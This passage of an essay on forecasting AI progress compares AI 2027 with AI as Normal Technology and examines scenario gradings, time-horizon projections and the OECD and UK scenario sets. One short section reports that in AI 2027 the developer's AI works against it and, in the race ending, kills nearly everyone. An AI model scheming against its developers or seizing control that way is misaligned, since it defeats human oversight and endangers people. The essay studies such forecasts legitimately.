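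Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. They tried to limit the effect of this by publishing reviews and logs, and by repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent also failed to produce anything new, though it did find some realistic data, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do this kind of research.

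The rejections fit *AI as Normal Technology*, but they are only weak evidence against *AI 2027*. Suppose *AI 2027* had given the agents a 25 per cent chance of an acceptance, and *AI as Normal Technology* had given them 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but plausible given median dates for strong AGI of 2030 to 2035. A rejection would then favour *AI as Normal Technology* by 90 to 75, or 1.2 to 1, whereas an acceptance would have favoured *AI 2027* by 2.5 to 1.

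A reader of the joint essay had anticipated this mixed result, asking whether AI that did 60 or 70 per cent of AI research tasks, while humans still supplied the creative ideas, would still count as normal technology. By the simple formula above, research would go about three times as fast, which is a large change but not an explosion. Both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor would predict such a stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to last much longer. Repeating the experiment would therefore make it more informative, because a rejection in 2032 would be much harder to reconcile with *AI 2027* than one in 2026.

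It is also unclear how much the agents' weakness at open-ended research would slow AI development. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on such research and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. If improving scores is enough, agents could transform AI development without ever writing an acceptable conference paper.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and made the measurement of self-improvement one of its four main subjects. They described a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. This claim is more testable than most in the 2025 essay, because *AI 2027* implies that the gap should close as AI takes over research. Two rejected papers from one summer can show that a gap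 exists but not that it is growing, which the planned repeats could show.

### A discovery that neither side expected

In November 2025, both camps agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Less than a year later, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with up to three parts each. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster method on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked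 proof.

On an ordinary reading, the shared expectation has failed, more than two years early. Someone could defend it by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that an independent discoverer must also choose the problem, and the joint essay doesn't define either term. But anyone who wanted those exclusions should have written them down in 2025.

The result also complicates the explanation of why the research agents failed. A computer can check a proof, so 3-SAT falls on the checkable side of the gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe. Kirgis and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in August, before the discovery. But a proof checker doesn't supply ideas, and finding a new method for 3-SAT takes the kind of creativity that the agents seemed to lack in their conference papers. Perhaps their greater weakness was in judging their own work when they had no certain way to check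 whether it was good.

If both camps had given the discovery the same probability, the likelihood ratio would be 1. But two people can agree that an event probably won't happen and still give it very different probabilities. If one says 30 per cent and the other 5, both can sign the same statement, yet the event, if it happens, will favour the first by 6 to 1. *AI 2027* only barely accepted the expectations for 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor accepted them without hesitation. The discovery therefore probably favours *AI 2027*, though nobody can calculate by how much, because neither side wrote down a number. The workshop looked for strong disagreements, but it might also have found useful differences within the agreements if it had asked for probabilities.

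A shared failure also makes it more likely that neither account is right. Suppose a forecaster had given each account 40 per cent and the remainder hypothesis 20, and thought the discovery had a 5 per cent chance under either account and a 20 per cent chance if neither was right. After the discovery, each account falls to 25 per cent and the remainder rises to 50. The odds between the two accounts haven't changed, but the forecaster now has much more reason to look for a third.

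Gilbert and Barringer similarly shared the false assumption about buried iron at Meteor Crater. When rivals agree about AI, it may also be because they share a belief that neither has examined. A possible third account is that AI will keep making discoveries wherever a computer can check the answer but remain a poor researcher where only experienced people can judge the work. This account predicts more results like the one on 3-SAT and more rejected conference papers, so a few acceptances in future shadow evaluations would be strong evidence against it.

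## Grading AI 2027: what one scenario's record can show

Unlike *AI as Normal Technology*, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is full of dates and figures. Kokotajlo and colleagues made concrete predictions partly to "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". They have since graded the scenario twice, carefully and with fairly good results. The grades measure how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path, but they don't compare that path with any other.

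### From predictions to a pace

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published the first grading, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in February. It gave each of 15 numerical predictions about 2025 a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity is moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's market value was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. Growth that took two or three months in the story took about six months in reality, and the team scored valuation at 44 per cent.

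| Quantity | Prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Gained 2.5 of the 13 points |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 44% |
| Coding time horizon at 80 per cent success | Two versions of the curve | Close to the slower one | 104% or 66% |
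| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rises during 2025 | Ended 2025 near the level the team had assumed for the start | 17% |
| Computing power | Grows rapidly | Grew rapidly, but probably without a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two scores because the graph the team first shared contained an error. Actual progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the model behind the scenario.

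Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The mean pace across all 15 was 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. The team thought these figures gave computing too much weight, because they were much less sure how capable AI would become with a given amount of it. To their credit, they used a less flattering method, averaging within each category and then across categories. This gave 58 to 66 per cent, which they reported as "roughly 65%".

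They then used the pace to move the scenario's dates:

**months in reality = months in the scenario / pace**

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year begins 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start of the takeoff to December 2027. The same calculation puts its end in mid-2029. The team moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers.

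Most of the predictions without numbers also did well. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable and struggled to gain wide use, while coding agents sold fast. One prediction was clearly wrong. The scenario predicted a gap of three to nine months between the leading American companies, but the team now put it at two months or less. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from autumn 2025, found that essentially all the predictions for August had come true by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had taken six, a pace of about 83 per cent, though the reviewer noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

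### The score for AI research

The 17 per cent figure provoked an argument because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this speed-up was the most important part of the forecast, and that the overall 65 per cent mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the past.

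When the AI 2027 team wrote the scenario, it estimated that AI was already speeding up research. METR later found in a randomised trial that open-source software developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI 2027 team then lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of the year.

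Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5 times, and the team now thinks it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, the speed-up has risen by 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, a score of 17 per cent. If the revised starting point is used instead, it has risen by 0.2, and the score is 67 per cent.

Kokotajlo said that the line has about the predicted slope but sits lower than the team expected. That is a fair defence of the predicted rate, and the AI Futures Project claimed only that the grade is "arguably" too harsh. But the level matters because a line that starts lower and rises at the same rate reaches full automation later. The team was also wrong about the present rather than the future, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to measure the present better before forecasting.

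### August and November

By August the grade had risen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on which quantities they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent as his single figure, which would bring full coding automation in mid-2027.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from faster progress. The AI Futures Project had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it now graded the speed-up of AI research separately for public and internal models. In February the result had ranged from 58 to 84 per cent depending only on which average was used, so a rise from 65 to 75 could easily come from a change of method. Other evidence does suggest faster progress. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland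 and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved more quickly than the three had expected. Kokotajlo brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The worst numerical error in August was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the survey the team used. The chapter on early 2026, about automated coding, had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter had held up less well, because the team saw no sign that the Chinese government had recognized the importance of AI and consolidated the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario.

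In November the team responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with new forecasts, but not a full regrade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

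So an item closely related to the one with the worst score in February was ahead of schedule by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's forecasting model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an acceleration by November. The acceleration was therefore evidence for the 2025 scenario over the team's newer model. The team looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

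The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers other explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, and staff who say that AI makes them 12 times faster are probably exaggerating. He calculates that a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. He also points out that Google DeepMind caught up in public models without any sign of a similar acceleration.

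### What a rival would have predicted

The team's method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and adjust the speed. The check allows the scenario to fail, but the team has never specified what would count as veering off. Without that criterion, any pace of progress can be converted into a new takeoff date. At 30 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin in early 2031, with the story otherwise unchanged. Each slow year then seems only to delay the takeoff, when it might be evidence that the takeoff isn't coming.

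Stretching the dates also assumes that progress before the turning point predicts what happens after it, but nearly all the predictions graded so far concern the period before it. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a massive discontinuity, and that the first doesn't imply the second.

A fairer test is to ask what other accounts would have predicted for the same items. The table includes one account in which AI progress levels off and another, by Narayanan and Kapoor, in which AI may improve quickly but people put it to use slowly. Neither gives figures for these items, so their entries are reconstructed.

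| Item | *AI 2027* | Progress levels off | Normal technology | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents impress people but bungle tasks in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Computing power grows through 2025 | Yes | Yes, since companies had already ordered it | Yes | Almost none |
| Coding benchmark scores | Rise very fast | Flatten | Rise at almost any speed | Some, mainly against levelling off |
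| AI companies' revenue | Rises very fast | Flattens | Rises more slowly | Some |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Keeps growing | Stalls | Grows without an explosion | Strong against levelling off |

Some invented probabilities show how the comparison works. Suppose the chance of a SWE-bench score as low as 75 per cent in mid-2025 was 10 per cent under *AI 2027*, 50 per cent if progress was levelling off and 20 per cent under normal technology. The actual score then counts against *AI 2027* by 5 to 1 relative to levelling off and 2 to 1 relative to normal technology. Suppose also that the chance of $18 billion in revenue was 50 per cent under *AI 2027*, 10 per cent under levelling off and 25 per cent under normal technology. Revenue then favours *AI 2027* by the same ratios, and the two results cancel out. A pace average would combine them into a figure somewhat below 100 per cent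 and hide that they favour different accounts.

Revenue is also ambiguous evidence of AI's abilities. In its exchange with Kokotajlo and Lifland, Second Thoughts put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. That is extraordinary for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores imply, which suggests businesses are finding AI hard to use. Kokotajlo considered the same revenue good evidence of real-world ability.

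The acceleration of AI research is the best of these items. If progress were levelling off, METR would have been very unlikely to find it doubling. But forecasters have only an estimate of the acceleration, and extra computing power or flattering self-reports could make that estimate high under any account. If, allowing for such errors, a high estimate had a 40 per cent chance under *AI 2027* and a 10 per cent chance under the levelling-off account, the ratio would be 4.

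The ratio is smaller against the normal technology account, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow for rapid progress in laboratories. Tadepalli makes a similar point about people who expect superintelligence to take a long time. They mostly doubt the step from automated AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything, and METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

Second Thoughts originally wrote that the two main views' predictions don't diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation and might include no "smoking guns". The newsletter changed the sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge much, which seems about right for the items graded so far. In February, the AI Futures Project listed its figures for the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualised revenue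 for the leading company and a research speed-up of 1.9 times. Even then, it doubted that these figures would show with much confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

### The 2025 survey and the 2021 scenario

A survey supplies some of the comparison that the grading lacks. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organiser, AI Digest, to analyse 421 people's forecasts about 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

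| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
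| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be luck. If benchmark results distinguished the two outlooks well, one group should have been clearly more accurate. The reason they didn't, Epoch AI suggests, is that Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree more about what high scores mean than about how fast scores will rise.

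Revenue surprised almost everyone. The typical respondent, who was more optimistic about AI than most people, guessed about half the true figure for three companies combined. *AI 2027* did much better by predicting $18 billion for one company. But if people with a similar outlook generally expected so little revenue, the outlook doesn't strongly predict high revenue, and the 50 per cent in the example above may be too high.

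Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", was also more accurate about technology than about society. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that, more than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted that models would reason in writing before answering, that companies would use more computing power when models answered, and that training runs would cost $100 million. It also correctly predicted a political development, sweeping American controls on chip exports, but it was too worried about propaganda. Kokotajlo acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". Some readers thought he was referring to *AI 2027*, but he told Second Thoughts that he meant the 2021 scenario.

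In both scenarios and the survey, forecasters were most accurate about what AI systems could do and less accurate about how the public and governments would respond. *AI 2027* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what happens outside the laboratory, so much of its good record comes from questions on which its critics could agree with it. Revenue is the important exception, and the result there favored the scenario.

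*AI 2027* still deserves credit compared with forecasters who expected much less progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Most groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were furthest off. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. If progress runs at 75 per cent of the pace a scenario predicted, that scenario can easily be closer to the truth than a forecast of almost no progress.

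### Two endings from the same premises

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They argued that writing out a whole path makes writers notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, much as military planners learn from playing through a war over Taiwan.

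Lifland and his co-authors never thought the exact path in AI 2027 was likely. He said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they might have given only a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. AI goals are so hard to predict that any specific guess is unlikely to be right.

AI 2027 has two endings. The second, written after the first was finished, is more hopeful but starts from "roughly the same premises". In both, the leading company finds signs in autumn 2027 that its AI is working against it. The endings differ because of what a small committee decides next. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops using the suspect system and builds one that its researchers can monitor.

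The two endings of AI 2027 diverge at a human choice and share one account of how AI works. Every event before the committee meets is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 or 2026 could not favour either ending. If the world reached the fork, we would learn from the committee's decision how people act under pressure, but not whether AI can automate its own research. Such branches suit Chamberlin's advice on practical affairs, because they prepare someone to act in either case.

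The hopeful ending does contain one claim about AI that could have a rival, that a fairly short slowdown gives researchers enough time to make the system safe. A third ending, in which the committee makes the same choice but the new system turns out just as dangerous, would have tested that claim against an alternative.

### Other people's scenarios

The team encouraged readers to "debate and counter" the scenario and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Some later scenarios kept the takeoff, which critics dispute. The "2032 takeoff story" of November 2025 delayed it by five years, which would visibly change what should happen in 2028. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which is about what follows once superhuman AIs exist.

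*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a list of counter-predictions, comes closer to a true rival. It predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers by the end of 2027 and will not substantially speed up software projects. But Lifland, in his reply, agreed with most of it as a median forecast. *AI 2027* had been about his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he gave roughly a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. The list therefore disputes the scenario but is much closer to Lifland's own central forecast.

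The list and Lifland were also both wrong in predicting that AI would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident. By the end of October 2026, AI systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A dated disagreement with the scenario remains unresolved. *AI 2027* has developers making video games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027, and *My AI Predictions for 2027* says this will not happen.

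## Official scenario sets: several futures without probabilities

Governments have to plan for AI without knowing whether *AI 2027* or its critics are right, so official bodies usually write several scenarios. In February, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) described four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In June, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published five. Both teams developed each scenario with some care, as Chamberlin recommended, but neither assigned probabilities to them.

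### Four speeds of progress

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and extended recent trends to 2030. They scored the AI in each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

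| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Scores | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Does short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help | 2 to 3 | Airliner speeds, which levelled off near 500 knots around 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | 2 to 4 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 3 to 4 | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chips' computing power |
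| Progress Accelerates | Matches or beats people at most or all mental tasks | 4 to 5 | The falling cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each scenario. A stall could happen, for example, if training models to reason doesn't help much outside mathematics and coding. But researchers have kept finding better algorithms, and will probably find more by 2030. Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities improve faster than others. In one variant of the stall, "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at tasks like coding and mathematics but at little else.

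These four are close to the true rivals that Platt's method needs, because progress can't stall and accelerate over the same period. The scores are less useful for telling them apart. Progress Stalls and Progress Slows differ on only four of the nine abilities, and creativity isn't one of them, so an assessor who gave AI a 3 for creativity in 2030 couldn't tell from that score which of the two had happened. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their list doesn't cover every plausible future, but they don't include a remainder hypothesis.

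### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers politics and economics as well as technology. It updates a set that GO-Science began in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original team chose five important uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

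For the 2026 set, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
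| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Chamberlin would have kept all 13 combinations from 2023. The experts dropped eight that had passed the coherence test, because 13 scenarios are too many for a workshop. That reason is sensible but unrelated to how likely the eight were.

The 2026 set departs further from Platt. GO-Science says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will include elements of each or move from one into another, so no observation can exclude a scenario. Each scenario also combines six claims. If cooperation collapses in a world that otherwise looks like Augmented Growth, a reader can't tell whether the scenario has failed or is five-sixths right. Monitoring the six uncertainties separately would be easier.

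GO-Science tells policymakers to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching, but leaves them to find the answer. Its narratives contain some possible indicators. Both slow scenarios have a stock market correction in 2028, so a crash that year would favour them over the other three but wouldn't help to choose between them. A better indicator is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. GO-Science puts the current lag at around three months. It shrinks in Open Frontier and grows to about 18 months in Transformation Economy, so a lag of a year in 2028 would count heavily against Open Frontier. Measurements of capability will help less before 2028, because progress in the slow scenarios slows only after that year, and the sudden changes in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029.

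None of the five scenarios includes a stall, since even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Four months earlier, Hobbs and colleagues had concluded that the evidence could not rule out a plateau at about the level of 2025. A minister who read both reports would reasonably want to know how likely a stall is, but neither report includes an estimate. GO-Science lists continued improvement in AI among its key findings, as a theme that recurs across the scenarios, but it recurs because even the lowest capability score assumes it.

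### Deep uncertainty and the forecasters' reply

GO-Science left probabilities out on principle. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It argues that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Scenarios are still useful because policymakers can stress-test a plan against each one. Similarly, an engineer can learn that a bridge would collapse under a 60-tonne lorry without knowing how often such lorries will cross it.

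Several practical arguments support leaving out probabilities. A reader who sees that one scenario has a 50 per cent chance may prepare only for that one, a mistake Dewar and colleagues found among national security planners. GO-Science's scenarios also assume that the UK government takes no action, so that departments can test their own policies against them, whereas a forecast would have to predict the government's response. Hobbs and colleagues add that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

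Ignorance is also hard to turn into probabilities. Someone who knows nothing might give each of GO-Science's five scenarios a 20 per cent chance. Two of the five include a slowdown, so a slowdown would be 40 per cent likely. But the five scenarios share three paths of capability, one of which is a slowdown, and giving each path an equal chance makes a slowdown 33 per cent likely. The figures differ only because GO-Science split some paths into more scenarios than others.

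Forecasters can still object that officials will use probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Scoblic and Tetlock, who proposed question clusters, argue that every policy is a prediction. Suppose a reserve fund costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion, but only in Take-Off. Setting it up makes sense if Take-Off has more than a 20 per cent chance. A department that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to set up the fund, and either decision implies a view about whether the chance exceeds 20 per cent.

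GO-Science's own case study supports the forecasters. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department took advanced AI as a baseline assumption because it thought the important question was how the health system would use the technology. That may have been a good way to find weaknesses in its plans, but leaving out both slow scenarios also gave them a weight of zero, which no one had to justify.

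The OECD and UK authors also judge probability in words. They call scenarios plausible, remove implausible combinations, and describe some developments as likely. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Readers can tell that the experts thought the middle scenarios more likely than those at the ends, but not how much more likely.

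The case against assigning probabilities is strongest for cheap precautions that help in several futures, since a department can take those without knowing which future is coming. It is much weaker for expensive precautions that help in only one.

### Putting numbers on scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the eight-week search for cruxes about AI risk, instead asks a panel of experts to give probabilities to scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Asking the same experts again would show how much new evidence had changed their estimates, a comparison the OECD and UK reports don't allow because they give no probabilities. The institute's scenarios are so broad that they still need a rule for deciding which one came true, because a world with excellent programming agents and clumsy robots could resemble all three.

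The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a regularly updated outlook from Germany, combines probabilities with signposts. In August 2026 the institute gave a plateau a 5 per cent chance over 36 months, progress at the recent pace 50 per cent, and faster progress 45 per cent. The outlook tracks four drivers of progress: new model designs, the reliability of agents, AI's contribution to its own development, and robots. Each driver has thresholds. For example, annual deployments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots by 2028 would be a sign of continued progress, and more than 100,000 would be a sign of acceleration. The institute promises to review the evidence within two weeks of a major surprise and to explain any change of more than five percentage points.

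The institute's probabilities affect its advice. It sorts 33 proposed measures by the futures in which they would be needed. It recommends AI competence centres for public administration in every case. Defences against autonomous cyberattacks are needed unless progress stops, and the institute sees a 95 per cent chance that it won't. Contingency plans for severe job losses are needed only if progress accelerates, which the institute considers 45 per cent likely. Readers who disagree with that estimate can see which recommendations would change.

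But a reader can't work out where the 45 came from. The institute says which projection each signal favours but not how probable the signal would be under the others, so there are no likelihood ratios to check. SWE-bench, the software test used in grading *AI 2027*, counts as a signal for both agents and AI research, so a rise in one score could push the probabilities up twice. One threshold was also out of date. A plateau was supposed to mean that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, stayed below 50 per cent, but the institute's own page gave the best score as 84.6 per cent.

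The institute describes its three projections as covering every possibility, because one of them will be closest to what happens. The OECD's Progress Slows scenario doesn't clearly fit any of them and would have to count as either a plateau or continued progress. The 5 per cent therefore isn't an estimate of how likely AI is to disappoint its enthusiasts, since someone could accept that figure and still think a marked slowdown quite likely.

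### Time horizons as signposts

The OECD paper provides the best basis for signposts of any of these sets. Hobbs and colleagues projected METR's estimates of AI's time horizon at 50 per cent success to mid-2030 for seven kinds of task. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last. In Progress Continues, the horizon keeps doubling at the observed rate, which for software was every seven months. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

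| Task | Horizon in 2025 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Hard mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
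| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The days and months in the table count all 24 hours of each day. A month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take a person working eight hours each weekday more than four calendar months. The 24 days for software are about 14 working weeks. The table also shows which measurements would be worth making. Measurements of the robot arm could distinguish all four scenarios. Measurements in mathematics couldn't distinguish continued from accelerating progress, since both exceed a month, and neither could measurements of driving.

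Anyone comparing these projections with new results has to use the same success rate. The paper's graph of the four scenarios shows software horizons at 80 per cent success, while the table and METR's headline figures use 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5, the starting point, could do 26-minute tasks at 80 per cent and 137-minute tasks at 50 per cent. (The paper's text once gives the 50 per cent figure as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) The ceiling in Progress Stalls is double GPT-5's horizon, or 52 minutes at 80 per cent and 274 minutes (just over four and a half hours) at 50 per cent.

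GO-Science reports that METR's estimate had reached 12 hours at about 50 per cent success by February 2026. Correctly compared, that is 2.6 times the ceiling, far more than Progress Stalls allows, although it looks like 14 times when compared with the line on the graph. Because the OECD paper used evidence only up to October 2025, software had already passed its ceiling by the month it was published.

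The other software projections were also too slow. If the curves start in October 2025, they reach about 8 hours by the end of 2026 in Progress Slows, 9 in Progress Continues and 10 in Progress Accelerates. A measurement at that date could hardly have distinguished the three, even if one had been right. Their projections for the end of 2027, roughly 16, 30 and 50 hours, are far enough apart to distinguish. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10 per cent acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and mention a version in which each doubling is 30 per cent faster. Even that version would not have reached 12 hours until around the end of 2026.

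The main error seems to have been the seven-month doubling time with which all the curves begin, so the results don't establish that Progress Accelerates is correct. GO-Science also says that horizons double about every seven months, although its own figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling about every three. Steady doubling every three months would be continued progress at a higher speed. To show acceleration, forecasters would need to find that the doubling time was getting shorter.

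### How to save a stall

The 12-hour result rules out a stall in software at about the 2025 level. It doesn't rule out the narrow-tool variant, because METR's estimate comes from software tasks, and coding also improves in that variant. GO-Science warns that the measure provides little information about messier kinds of work. Evidence against the variant would have to come from other rows of the table, such as the one on navigating websites, or from work that can't be checked automatically.

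A defender of a slowdown scenario can also move its start date. Hobbs and colleagues suggest, for example, that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is easier to contradict because it sets an earlier date. It has five scenarios, each with two endings, and in its Plateau scenario a shortage of data and investment has flattened progress by late 2026. In November 2026, METR found software time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, which is strong evidence against that date. GO-Science's slowdowns can't be tested this way yet because they begin after 2028.

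Someone could restart the OECD's version in the same way. Doubling February's 12 hours gives a new ceiling of 24 hours, which the November result has already passed, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. Doubling the November result would raise the ceiling to 54 hours, and if the ceiling is raised after every measurement, no result can prove it wrong.

A forecaster can legitimately move the date if they also lower the probability. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone gives a 40 per cent chance that a stall will begin by the end of 2030, spread evenly at 8 per cent a year. If 2026 passes and progress clearly hasn't stalled, that year's 8 per cent is gone, and the chance of a stall in the remaining four years is 32/92, or about 35 per cent. After another year without a stall it is 24/84, or about 29 per cent, and by the end of 2029 it is about 12 per cent. A forecaster who still says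 40 per cent at the end of 2027 needs a new reason to expect a stall.

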